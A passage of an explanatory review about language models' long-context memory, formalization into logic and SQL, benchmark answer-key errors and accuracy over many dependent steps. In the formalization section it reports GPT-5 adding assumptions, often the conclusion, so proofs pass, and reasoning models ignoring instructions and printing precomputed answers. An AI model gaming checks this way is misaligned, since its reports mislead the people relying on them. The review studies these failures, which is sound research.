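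In *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple (2026) conclude more generally that most of the benefit comes from handling the text through code, rather than from calls to a model. When they reran the GPT-5 tests, the score on OOLONG was 53.0 with the calls and 50.5 without, a gap of 2.5 points compared with 20 originally. On BrowseComp-Plus and on questions about computer code, GPT-5 did better without the calls. On texts shorter than 131,000 tokens, RLMs often scored below the model alone. The conclusion fits the three benchmarks they used, but they didn't test OOLONG-Pairs, where deeper recursion had helped most.

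Coding agents offer a simpler way to keep text outside the model. In *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) put each long text in a file and gave it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (not the 2021 model of the same name). On a broader sample of synthetic OOLONG questions, Codex scored 71.8 and an RLM 64.4, both using GPT-5, while GPT-5 alone scored 59.2. A ReAct agent that could only retrieve passages scored 31.4, far below GPT-5 alone. Retrieving a few relevant passages helps little when the answer depends on the whole text.

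Codex had a weakness too. When asked which user had the most contradictory pairs of sentences, it wrote a program that looked for words such as "no", "not" and "never". *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tried to fix this by having the main agent write a script that starts many other agents, each with its own tools and context window, to read the entries. With GPT-5, this system scored 81.4. It scored at least 86 at every length up to 64,000 tokens but between 53 and 80 on longer texts, though each length had only about 15 questions.

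### A table of deductions in Clue

In an RLM, the model decides what to store and when to read it. In *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (Ansell and Toney-Wails, 2026), software keeps the state instead and puts it in the prompt at every turn, which gives the model external memory without the overhead of calling tools.

One test used a text version of Clue, a board game in which six players try to identify three hidden cards: a suspect, a weapon and a room. On each turn, a player suggests one of each, and another player who holds any of those cards must privately show one. A player who can't show a card reveals that they hold none of the three.

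The software kept a "possibility matrix" for each player, with a row for each of the 21 cards and a column for each place a card could be (the six players and the envelope with the solution). Each cell contained yes, no or maybe.

GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each controlled three players. In six games without the matrix, players correctly named an average of 0.81 of the three hidden cards, and nobody got all three. Random guessing would get 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/9, or about 0.44. In six games with the matrix, 34 of the 36 players got all three. By round 18, the players without the matrix had seen nearly all the cards that weren't in the envelope, which should have been enough to work out the rest.

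However, the matrix software made deductions as well as storing information. It crossed off cards that a player couldn't hold, and once only one suspect, one weapon and one room remained, it gave the player the solution. In the games with the matrix, 33 of 36 players got this message before the end, so they only had to repeat it. Many still delayed. The accusation that ended the game came an average of 11.1 turns after GPT-4o-mini players first had the solution, and 8.2 turns after Gemini players did.

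A test of memory alone would need software that stores what each player has seen and leaves the deductions to the model. Ansell and Toney-Wails also suggest a comparison with tables the models write themselves, which would test whether the benefit comes from the layout or the software. Both models were small and not new in 2026, so a stronger reasoning model might benefit less.

In another six games, only two of the six players had the matrix. The four without it still named about 2.7 of the three cards correctly. Ansell and Toney-Wails think the matrix players' suggestions gave everyone better evidence. A player's score therefore depended on the other players as well as its own memory.

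### Memory that lasts between conversations

An assistant that talks to the same person for months can end up with a history too long or too expensive to reread each time. A persistent memory system picks out facts from past conversations, stores them in a database and retrieves the ones that seem relevant to a new question. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compared one such system, Mem0, with putting the whole history in the context window. GPT-5-mini answered the questions in both cases, and the smaller GPT-5-nano picked out the facts for Mem0.

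| Test | Average history, in tokens | Mem0 | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | 101,601 | 49.0% | 82.4% |
| LoCoMo | 15,966 | 57.7% | 92.9% |
| PersonaMem v2 | 22,997 | 62.5% | 69.8% |

Mem0 did worst when questions depended on details. On LongMemEval, it reduced each history to about 2,900 tokens of facts and lost much of what the questions needed. One user said they went to yoga twice a week and later said three times, but Mem0 kept the old figure and gave the wrong answer. The correction in the bin log could be lost in the same way. If the change from 15 units received to 12 never reaches the database, the database will keep the wrong number. The gap was much smaller on PersonaMem v2, which asks mostly about lasting preferences and habits that are easier to store as separate facts.

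Reading the whole history worked well only with a capable model. Given the full LongMemEval histories, GPT-OSS-120B scored 48.2%, about the same as Mem0 with GPT-5-mini.

Mem0's advantage was cost. For a history of about 100,000 tokens, using Mem0 to extract the facts and answer one question cost 4.5 cents, compared with 2.7 cents for putting the history in the prompt. But each later question cost only about 0.13 cents with Mem0, so it became cheaper after roughly ten questions. By 20 questions, Mem0 had cost 7.0 cents and the long prompt 9.5 cents, even though the calculation gave the long prompt a 90% discount on text the provider had already processed.

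Reported accuracy is much better for other memory systems. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 95.6% on LongMemEval for its developers' own system. It also lists Mem0 at 92.5% on LoCoMo, where Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit measured 57.7%. The version of Mem0, the models and the marking can differ between such tests, so the low scores are weak evidence against persistent memory in general. These benchmarks also test recall of conversations, in which a model has to decide what counts as a fact. A warehouse can skip that step by saving each delivery, move and correction as a separate database row.

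## Tests of parsing, from messy input to a program that runs

A database of deliveries doesn't help if its rows are wrong, and a model often has to produce those rows from hastily written messages. Suppose a message reads "two boxes of 12 for bin A came Tuesday", and a manager later asks how many units A received that day. The model first has to work out from the message that 24 units arrived. Then it has to turn the manager's question into a query that adds up the right rows. Finally, the query has to use syntax and column names that the database accepts.

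Only a mistake in that last job reliably produces an error message. If the model asks for a column named `quantity` when the real name is `units`, the database rejects the query, and an agent can try again. If the model recorded 12 units instead of 24, the query runs and returns 12. This query, in the database language SQL, also runs:

```sql
SELECT SUM(d.units)
FROM deliveries d JOIN comments c ON c.delivery_id = d.id
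WHERE d.bin = 'A' AND d.day = 'Tuesday';
```

The join combines each delivery with the staff comments about it. A delivery with two comments appears twice, so the query counts its 24 units as 48. The total leaves out any delivery with no comments.

Translations into logic can also go wrong without any visible error. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes `like` in one formula and `likes` in another. A logic solver treats them as two unrelated relations, so it can't connect the facts. A chain of thought avoids this mistake because it stays in ordinary language, but the model then has to do all the deduction itself.

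### Logic solvers in 2023

Two studies from 2023 tested whether handing the deduction to a solver makes up for the risk of translation errors. In *Logic-LM*, Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) had a model translate each problem into a formal language suited to it. A solver worked out the answer, and a final step matched the result to one of the multiple-choice options. If the solver couldn't run the translation, they used the model's chain-of-thought answer instead.

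They used five sets of problems. PrOntoQA and ProofWriter consist mostly of computer-generated deductions, and FOLIO was written by experts. The LogicalDeduction problems involve putting objects in order, and those in AR-LSAT come from the American law school admission test. The table shows the results with GPT-4.

| Problems | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | Translations that ran | Right answers among those that ran |
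|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 98.79% | 83.20% | 100.0% | 83.2% |
| ProofWriter | 68.11% | 79.66% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| FOLIO | 70.58% | 78.92% | 79.9% | 80.4% |
| LogicalDeduction | 75.25% | 87.63% | 100.0% | 87.6% |
| AR-LSAT | 35.06% | 43.04% | 32.6% | 60.0% |

Logic-LM's headline improvement of 18.4% over chain-of-thought prompting is relative. The average gain was about 9 percentage points with GPT-3.5 and 5 with GPT-4.

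All of Logic-LM's translations ran on PrOntoQA, but about one in six answers was wrong, and plain chain-of-thought prompting did much better. On AR-LSAT, two-thirds of its translations didn't run, so more than half of its right answers came from the backup chain of thought.

Pan and colleagues also tried showing the model the solver's error message and letting it revise its translation. On FOLIO, this raised the share of GPT-4's translations that ran from 79.9% to 85.8%, but accuracy among them fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. An error message can help a model write a formula that the solver accepts, but it can't show that the formula means something different from the sentence. In one case, GPT-4 confused "above" with "below" and wrote a valid constraint that put Dan and Eve in the wrong order.

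*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler design. A model translated every sentence into first-order logic, a notation for statements about objects and their properties, and a theorem prover called Prover9 decided whether the conclusion was true, false or uncertain. The study ran both this method and chain-of-thought prompting ten times per problem and took each method's most common answer.

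With GPT-4, LINC scored 98.3% on ProofWriter, 26 points above chain-of-thought prompting. On FOLIO, which uses more natural language, LINC scored 72.5% and chain-of-thought prompting 75.3%, not a statistically significant difference. As a control, the researchers had models write the formulas and then answer without the prover. This was generally no better than answering immediately, so the benefit came from running the prover rather than from writing the formulas.

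### Translation errors and chain errors

Olausson and colleagues read through the failures of both methods and found three kinds for each.

| Method | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| LINC | Leaves out an obvious fact that the text doesn't state | A person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry read *Walden*. No formula states that Harry is a person, so the prover can't conclude that he gained knowledge. |
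| LINC | Loses a stated fact through the choice of symbols | The single symbol `NaziGermanPolitician` describes Heinrich Schmidt, so the prover can't conclude that he was German. |
| LINC | Breaks the rules of the notation | `Summer` is a property in `Summer(July4)` but an object in `Loves(Alex, Summer)`. |
| Chain | Gives an answer that doesn't match the reasoning | The chain finds no evidence that platypuses are reptiles, then answers "false" instead of "uncertain". |
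| Chain | Makes an invalid deduction | Students with an F1 visa have to apply for permission to work. Mike has to apply, so the chain concludes that he has an F1 visa. |
| Chain | Fails to find a complicated proof | On ProofWriter, GPT-3.5's chains did no better than guessing when a proof needed two or more steps. |

Only the third kind of error stops the prover, and it affected 13% of GPT-4's translations. The first two lose information without warning and leave the prover too little to work with, so LINC answered "uncertain" on 57% of the FOLIO problems, compared with 41% for the chain. When LINC answered true or false, it was right 93% of the time, against 81% for the chain. It was the safer method where a false claim would do harm, but it found the answer to fewer of the problems that could be settled as true or false (60%, against 75%).

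The two methods mostly failed on different problems. Out of 182, LINC got 50 wrong and chain-of-thought prompting got 45 wrong, but both failed on only 21, and 16 of those problems were themselves ambiguous or faulty. A perfect selector between the two answers would have got 161 right, or 88%. Olausson and colleagues didn't build such a selector, and disagreement between the methods would show only that one of them was wrong, not which.

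### Formalization by newer models

Syntax is now a minor problem for strong models, but small ones still need help with it. In *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026), Thatikonda, Han and colleagues reduced small models' errors with extra training and a separate check that each relation takes the right number of arguments. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the first error in a stronger model's failed proof tended to be in logic rather than formatting.

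In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate problems into Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. The models could revise up to three times after an error message. At least 98% of GPT-5's output passed the checker, and GPT-5 answered 85.3% of those FOLIO problems correctly.

A proof can be valid even if the translation is unfaithful, so the researchers checked whether models distorted the translation to make a proof succeed. They found no sign that models did this systematically when translating and proving in one go. Claude Opus 4.5, used as a reviewer, examined 124 wrong answers and judged the translation faithful in 95 of them. A valid proof from a faithful translation should give the right answer, so either the problems or their official answers were faulty, as the researchers confirmed for several FOLIO problems,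 or the reviewing model missed translation errors, as it did in at least one case.

Separating translation from proof made cheating easier to spot but didn't prevent it. When GPT-5 had to finalize its translation before writing a proof, it added new assumptions in 107 of 909 runs. In more than half of these, it assumed the conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed a finalized translation, but its mistakes were already in the translation, so comparing the two stages can't reveal them.

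Formalization also has a stronger alternative than it did in 2023, because reasoning models have become good at solving the problems in text. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on scheduling, trip planning and logic puzzles. Models either solved each problem themselves or wrote a program to solve it, in ordinary Python or for the Z3 constraint solver. Writing a program did worse in 12 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and task, and in 4 of 8 combinations for models without built-in reasoning, even though the models had up to five chances to revise their programs.

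To find out why, the researchers examined 80 failures by Qwen3 and GPT-5. Most of the programs encoded a constraint wrongly, for example by treating the start of a time slot as its end. These programs ran but printed a wrong schedule. Revision fixed most crashes and most cases where the solver found no solution, but wrong schedules never triggered it because they produced no error.

Reasoning models also make the comparison less clear, because they often solve the problem before they write the program. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three open reasoning models that had instructions to leave the solving to the program. In 85% of the attempts, the model still tried out or ruled out possible answers in its reasoning. Most programs then recalculated the answer from scratch, but 9% of those that ran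 took all or part of it from the reasoning. At the extreme, 47 programs just printed an answer the model had already worked out. For the bin log, such a program would be `print(22, 13, 2)`.

A test that checks only the output can't distinguish a program that prints an answer from the reasoning from one that calculates the answer itself. When the reasoning was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed its answer were correct, while 32% of the 84 that did their own calculation still got the right answer. Warnings in the prompt reduced how often the model solved the problem in its reasoning by only about a quarter. Replacing names, times and places with placeholders, and giving the program the real values only when it ran, reduced it by 97% with no loss of accuracy. A developer can use the same method for stock records by showing the model the layout of the log and keeping the figures in a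 file.

The researchers couldn't rule out, however, that working through a problem first helps a model write code that runs. When the reasoning contained no preliminary solving, 25% of programs crashed, compared with 12% when it contained some.

### One sentence with two readings

Suppose bins B and C hold 13 and 2 units, as they do at the end of the bin log, and the next instruction is "Keep 5 units in B and C and ship the rest." This could mean 5 units altogether or 5 in each bin. A model might write:

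```python
b, c = 13, 2
print(b + c - 5)                        # ships 10
```

On the other reading, B ships 8 units and C, which has fewer than 5, ships none:

```python
print(max(b - 5, 0) + max(c - 5, 0))    # ships 8
```

Each program correctly translates something the manager might have meant. The interpreter runs either one without an error and outputs only 10 or 8. A chain of thought can add, "If you meant 5 in each bin, the answer is 8." The program writer could also print both results, but would first have to notice the ambiguity and decide to report it.

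A doubt expressed in a model's chain of thought may not appear in its final answer, as two of Kim and colleagues' FOLIO cases show. In the first, a premise was about winning at a place, and the conclusion was about winning at an event held there. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that treating the premise as a statement about the event "would make the theorem trivial", but then used that reading and proved the theorem. In the second, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. Its reasoning mentioned this interpretation and reached the verdict "uncertain", but its final answer was "true", when the correct answer was "false".

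One safeguard is to translate the text twice and compare. *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of Chinese logic problems, combined independent translations by two models with review by human experts, but warns that both models can still misread a sentence in the same way. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) translated chains of thought into logic so that a prover could check each step, and traced most of the method's own failures to the translation.

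An agent can also ask the person what they meant, though most tests don't allow this. *BIRD-INTERACT*, a benchmark for database assistants, uses multi-turn conversations because real users ask ambiguous questions and change their requirements.

### Strict output formats

If software accepts only a single number, the answer can't include the warning about the second reading, whether it comes from a chain or a program. Strict formats can also make the reasoning worse, as Lee and colleagues found in the experiments described earlier, but most of the loss disappeared when models reasoned first and formatted the answer afterwards. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from making the model reason and format at the same time. A developer can allow for this by placing a free-text field for reasoning and assumptions before the answer.

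More strictness could also help. Olausson and colleagues suggest letting a model choose only tokens that fit the grammar of the logic, which would eliminate syntax errors. This would have prevented GPT-4's unclosed bracket, but GPT-4 could still have omitted the fact that Harry is a person.

The choice of formal language is also a restriction. Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver, is arguably better suited to scheduling problems than ordinary Python, but Python did better in 15 of 24 combinations of model and task in the 2025 comparison by Amonkar and colleagues. They point out that models see far more general Python in training. In the 2026 experiments, many of Qwen's Z3 programs failed because they called functions that don't exist. A drawback of Python was that models did more of the solving in their reasoning when they had to write the search themselves.

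### Tables and databases

A model given a small table in its prompt can answer in prose, or write a query or program to do the calculation. Programs did much better in Chen and colleagues' tests on financial reports, described earlier, but they still often used the wrong values from the tables.

BIRD, a widely used benchmark, has 95 databases totaling 33.4 gigabytes, according to *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*. They average about 350 megabytes each, or very roughly 90 million tokens, far beyond any current context window. With databases this large, a model can't read all the data and answer in prose. It has to write SQL from a description of the tables, and the test checks whether the query returns the right result.

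In early results on BIRD, from 2023, ChatGPT scored 26.77%. Reasoning before writing the query raised this to 28.95%. Giving the model notes with background knowledge instead, such as what a code in a column stands for, raised it to 39.30%, and combining the notes with reasoning added less than a point. The main difficulty was missing information about the data, as with LINC's missing premise about Harry.

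Scores have risen a great deal since. In mid-2026, Google's Gemini-SQL2 reached 80.04%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at about 72.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 70.9%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. Data engineers and database students scored 92.96%. But BIRD's rankings mix different approaches. According to Google Cloud, one track restricts agents and elaborate preparation to measure the model alone. Scores from that track are a poor guide to what an agent can do.

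Before settling on a final query, an agent can list the tables, check how values are spelled in a column, run a draft and revise it if the result looks odd. This can catch some errors that produce no error message. In the delivery example, counting the rows before and after the join would show that some deliveries had appeared twice.

Spider 2.0 is a better test of this ability because its databases often have more than 1,000 columns and some answers need over 100 lines of SQL. The table shows how much one model's results can differ on Spider 2.0-Snow, a version with 547 questions. The scores come from XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* leaderboard. Spider-Agent is the benchmark team's own agent.

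| Model | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | DAIL-SQL, an earlier prompting method | 2.20 |
| GPT-4o | Spider-Agent | 12.98 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Spider-Agent | 24.50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | Spider-Agent | 24.31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Spider-Agent | 10.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AutoLink | 54.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DSR-SQL | 63.80 |

Extended thinking made no difference to Claude's score, while the choice of system changed DeepSeek-R1's sixfold. These are old models, and different teams submitted the entries, so we can't tell from the table which feature of a system helped. By May 2026, the top entry, Native mini, had reached 90.31. To let teams test themselves, the benchmark's organisers have published the expected results for all the questions, so some of the progress could come from tuning systems to those results.

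### Faults in the answer keys

Many of the official answers are wrong or open to dispute. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found faults in 52.8% of 498 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD, and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with published SQL. An agent flagged suspicious items, and SQL experts made the final decisions.

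People writing answer keys make the same mistakes as models. One Spider 2.0 question asks for the weather near a given latitude and longitude. The official query swaps the two numbers, so it runs but searches around the wrong place. A BIRD question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the official query uses a K-12 column, which also includes kindergarten. Jin and colleagues also counted ambiguous questions as faulty, so their figures overstate how often a correct query would lose marks. The Spider 2.0 team updated its official queries in October 2025, after the audit, so the error rate may now be lower.

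The faults are serious enough to change which system looks best. Jin and colleagues corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 open-source systems. One of them, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first, and others moved by up to nine places. The ranking on the uncorrected sample had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on BIRD's full development set, but only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected sample. The test was small, but a lead of a few points on BIRD is still weak evidence that one system writes better queries than another.

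## Tests of composition, as dependent steps add up

A model can read the bin log correctly, know the rule for corrections, and still get the wrong answer because of one slip. A longer log gives it more chances to slip. Chen and colleagues calculate that a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will almost never get 50 steps right in a row. The same calculation can be used to find the length of task a model can finish, given its accuracy on one step.

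### From step accuracy to horizon length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive this length, called the horizon length, from two assumptions. The model gets each step right with the same probability p, whatever happened before, and a single wrong step ruins the run. The chance of getting H steps right in a row is then p multiplied by itself H times. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s gives

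p^H = s, so H × ln(p) = ln(s), and H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 95% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 51 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 513 |

When per-step accuracy is high, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving that rate doubles the horizon. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a percentage point to the score on a single-step test but makes the horizon ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues argue that slow progress on short tests can therefore hide fast progress on long tasks. For stock records, the last column is more useful, because a model that finishes 69 steps half the time can finish only about five with 95% reliability.

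The formula also shows why writing a program helps. With 99% accuracy per line, a chain of thought has less than a 2% chance of processing a 400-line log without an error. If the model instead writes a ten-line program and gets each line right 99% of the time, its chance is 90%, because the interpreter does the repetition. A line of code can be harder to get right than a subtraction, so the real gap may be smaller. An agent that makes a separate tool call for each line of the log gains much less, since it still has to get 400 calls right.

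### Where the assumptions fail

Steps are rarely equally hard. In *LEAD* (2026), models worked through long puzzles with the solution strategy in the prompt, and their errors were concentrated on a few hard steps. Average step accuracy hides this variation. If 99 steps are certain to succeed and one has a 50% chance, the average is 99.5%, and the formula predicts a 61% chance of getting all 100 right, when the real chance is 50%.

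The horizon also depends on what counts as a step. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models without built-in reasoning on tasks of 5 to 50 steps. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the formula gives a horizon of 53 steps for updating seven variables, about 9 for rearranging a three-by-three grid, and fewer than 5 for tracking alliances and rivalries among ten agents. One new alliance can change many of the 45 relationships between the agents, so each step of that task takes far more work. Making the models write out the state in more detail didn't help.

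Errors aren't independent either, since a model that has just made a mistake is more likely to make another. If one mistake is enough to make a run fail, later mistakes don't change the outcome, so the horizon depends only on the error rate before the first mistake. In that case, when p is an average over all steps and errors cluster, the formula underestimates success, whereas Chapra and colleagues conclude that it overestimates it. For example, if 100 runs of 100 steps contain 100 errors in total, p is 0.99 and the formula predicts about 37 error-free runs, but if all the errors fall in ten of the runs, 90 are error-free.

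In tests, agents have done both better and worse than a constant error rate would predict. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, compared with a prediction of 0.758⁴, or 33.0%. The paper suggests that agents persist in their mistakes. Harder steps in the longer tasks seem a likelier cause, because clustered errors would raise the completion rate above the prediction. Across all ten models tested, average success fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the same calculation predicts about 34%, so most of these agents did better than predicted.

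One reason they might is recovery from mistakes, which the formula ignores. Models rarely recover within a single response. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) found that models seldom corrected themselves while following arithmetic procedures, and that their average accuracy fell by about 43 points between 5-step and 95-step procedures. Agents get more information but don't always use it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the trace contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents recover.

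### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues removed the need to make a plan so they could measure how well models carry one out. The prompt contained a dictionary that gave each of 100 five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct totals are 88 and then 57.

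The first tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of several sizes with thinking switched off. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns, which corresponds to a constant step accuracy of about 95%. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task requires no extra knowledge.

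Models did lookup and addition almost perfectly over long runs when either one was the whole task. Accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total. It declined fastest when they had to look up the numbers and keep the total at the same time.

### Whether mistakes lead to more mistakes

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. A turn counts as right if the model adds the correct number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early error doesn't automatically make later turns wrong. Either the growing text made the task harder, or the models imitated their own mistakes, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

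To separate the effect of text length from that of earlier mistakes, one experiment replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. When the whole history was correct, any loss since the first turn had to come from the length of the text. Smaller models lost accuracy in this condition, but very large ones such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 stayed nearly perfect. Mistakes in the history lowered even the very large models' accuracy, and more mistakes lowered it further.

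Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B's error-free runs were so short, because it begins only after the first mistake. It affects what happens next, especially whether a model can recover. Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks, and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures on each benchmark resembled self-conditioning. They warn that it's often a matter of opinion whether a step in such a task was right.

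*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows that a model can depend completely on its last answer. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, had to number each record in a long ledger. When Serval changed one of its numbers to be 10 too high, the model went on counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. In another 20 runs, software put the correct count before each later message, and the model returned to the correct count within two steps every time. This is a small example of external memory repairing an error the model would otherwise have carried forward.

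Thinking removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested. Accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. They suggest this is because reinforcement learning rewards the right answer rather than a likely continuation of the text, and because the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting didn't remove the effect in Gemma3 models, which still did worse after a history of mistakes.

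Asking models to recheck the total on every turn did not reliably fix the errors. It helped Gemma3 at first but filled the context window sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context window worked better, because each turn needs only the last total. This would fail on the bin log, where the correction in line 4 requires the model to return to line 1.

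### How many steps fit in one response

Sinha and colleagues then gave models many words at once and asked for the sum. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't handle more than six. The table shows how many words some leading 2025 models could add up in one response with at least 80% accuracy when allowed to reason first. The last column applies the horizon formula to those results.

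| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Pai and Xian measured a 62% success rate over 196 dependent tool calls, which implies about 1 error in 400 calls by the same formula.

Only the final sum counted in this test, so a model could make a mistake, correct it and still pass. Numbers can also be added in any order, so a model could add them in groups and check one group against another. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer could in theory add all the numbers in parallel, since the problem is in TC⁰. They therefore ran a second test with chains of two-by-two matrices, whose product depends on their order. Without reasoning, no model could reliably multiply even two matrices. As in the first test, reasoning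 substantially increased the number that models could handle.

### A claimed limit of 19 to 31 steps

Guo, Wu and Yiu are much more pessimistic in *The Deterministic Horizon* (ICML, 2026). They argue that the design of transformers limits how long a chain of thought can track an exact state, and they put the 50% horizon of twelve models at 19 to 31 steps.

In their main test, a model had to rearrange a list of 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours. For example, 3 1 2 becomes 1 2 3 in two swaps, first 3 with 1 and then 3 with 2. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, and the 5,000 puzzles had depths of 1 to 60. Software applied the model's swaps to the starting list and accepted the answer only if the result matched the target.

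Of the puzzles more than 20 swaps deep, the models solved 17–42% with a chain of thought and 76–94% with a solver that finds the shortest sequence of swaps. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy at each depth.

| Depth | Chain of thought | Chain of thought, given the number of swaps | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 87.5% | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| 11–20 | 64.5% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| 21–30 | 43.0% | 51.4% | 92.1% |
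| 31–40 | 25.8% | 30.4% | 89.4% |
| 41–50 | 13.9% | 16.3% | 86.7% |
| Over 50 | 6.6% | 8.0% | 82.3% |

The solver is exact, so the failures in the last column came from the model, which called the solver in the wrong format or copied lists incorrectly. The solver also helps the model more than a Python interpreter would, because the model doesn't have to write the program that finds the swaps. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison gives an upper limit on what a tool can add.

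Telling the models to reason for longer raised their scores by only about one point. Most of the loss therefore didn't come from models stopping when they could have kept reasoning, although a prompt instruction is a weak way to change how much a model reasons.

### An error rate that grows along the chain

To explain the fall in accuracy, Guo and colleagues drop the assumption that step accuracy is constant. In their model, the error rate at step d is

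ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L,

where ε₀ is the baseline error rate and γ/L is the amount that each further step adds. L stands for the number of steps over which attention keeps a usable record of the state, but the data determine only the ratio γ/L.

The chance of getting m steps right is (1 − ε(1)) × (1 − ε(2)) × … × (1 − ε(m)). Since 1 − x is never greater than e^(−x), and the numbers from 1 to m add up to m(m+1)/2, this chance is at most

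exp(−mε₀ − γm(m+1)/(2L)).

For GPT-4o, they estimate ε₀ at 0.02 and γ/L at 0.001, which gives:

| Steps (m) | mε₀ | γm(m+1)/(2L) | Sum | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.055 | 0.255 | 77.5% |
| 22 | 0.440 | 0.253 | 0.693 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.600 | 0.465 | 1.065 | 34.5% |

GPT-4o's measured accuracy was 78% at depth 10, fell below 50% at about depth 22, and was 34% at depth 30. The fitted model agrees closely with these results, but this is not an independent test because its two parameters were chosen to match them. Without its growth term, the model would put the 50% point at about 35 steps instead of 22. With the term included, it predicts that accuracy falls to 95% after only 2.4 steps.

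This calculation doesn't require errors to be independent, because each ε(d) is the error rate in runs that have been right so far. However, Guo and colleagues estimated those rates from final answers rather than individual steps. When they did examine individual steps, they found an error after 3.1% of correct steps and 8.9% of wrong ones. A constant error rate of 3.1% would also give a horizon of 22 steps. But it would give 73% at depth 10 and 39% at depth 30, which is a worse fit, so the evidence for a growing error rate is the shape of the curve rather than the horizon.

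Errors can also become more frequent because later steps are harder. In Serval's ledger, the model had to flag any code it had already seen. Its error rate on this task rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% in the next 200. By the formula, that increase would cut the horizon from about 365 steps to 63. But the later steps included repeats from up to 300 records earlier and had more old codes to confuse with new ones. For repeats only 5 or 40 records back, the model missed no more in the second half than in the first. It also made no errors in 8,000 steps of numbering, which was equally easy throughout. Similarly, the deeper swap puzzles tend to use longer lists, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that these puzzles alone can't separate the two effects.

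### The case for an architectural limit

Guo and colleagues attribute the growing error rate to attention. As a chain gets longer, the model spreads its attention over more text, and they argue that less of it reaches the tokens that record the current state. They measured this spread, called attention entropy, in five open models. Entropy increased with each step and correlated negatively with accuracy (−0.68 to −0.74). However, the number of steps affects both entropy and accuracy, and could produce such a correlation by itself.

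They calculate that the measured increase in entropy supplies only about 11% of the growth in errors that the model requires. They attribute the other 89% to a decline in attention to the tokens that hold the state, which they didn't measure separately. They estimate that one attention layer of a model like GPT-4o could pass on about 18,000 bits, while the order of a 16-item list takes only 44, so a shortage of total capacity is not the explanation.

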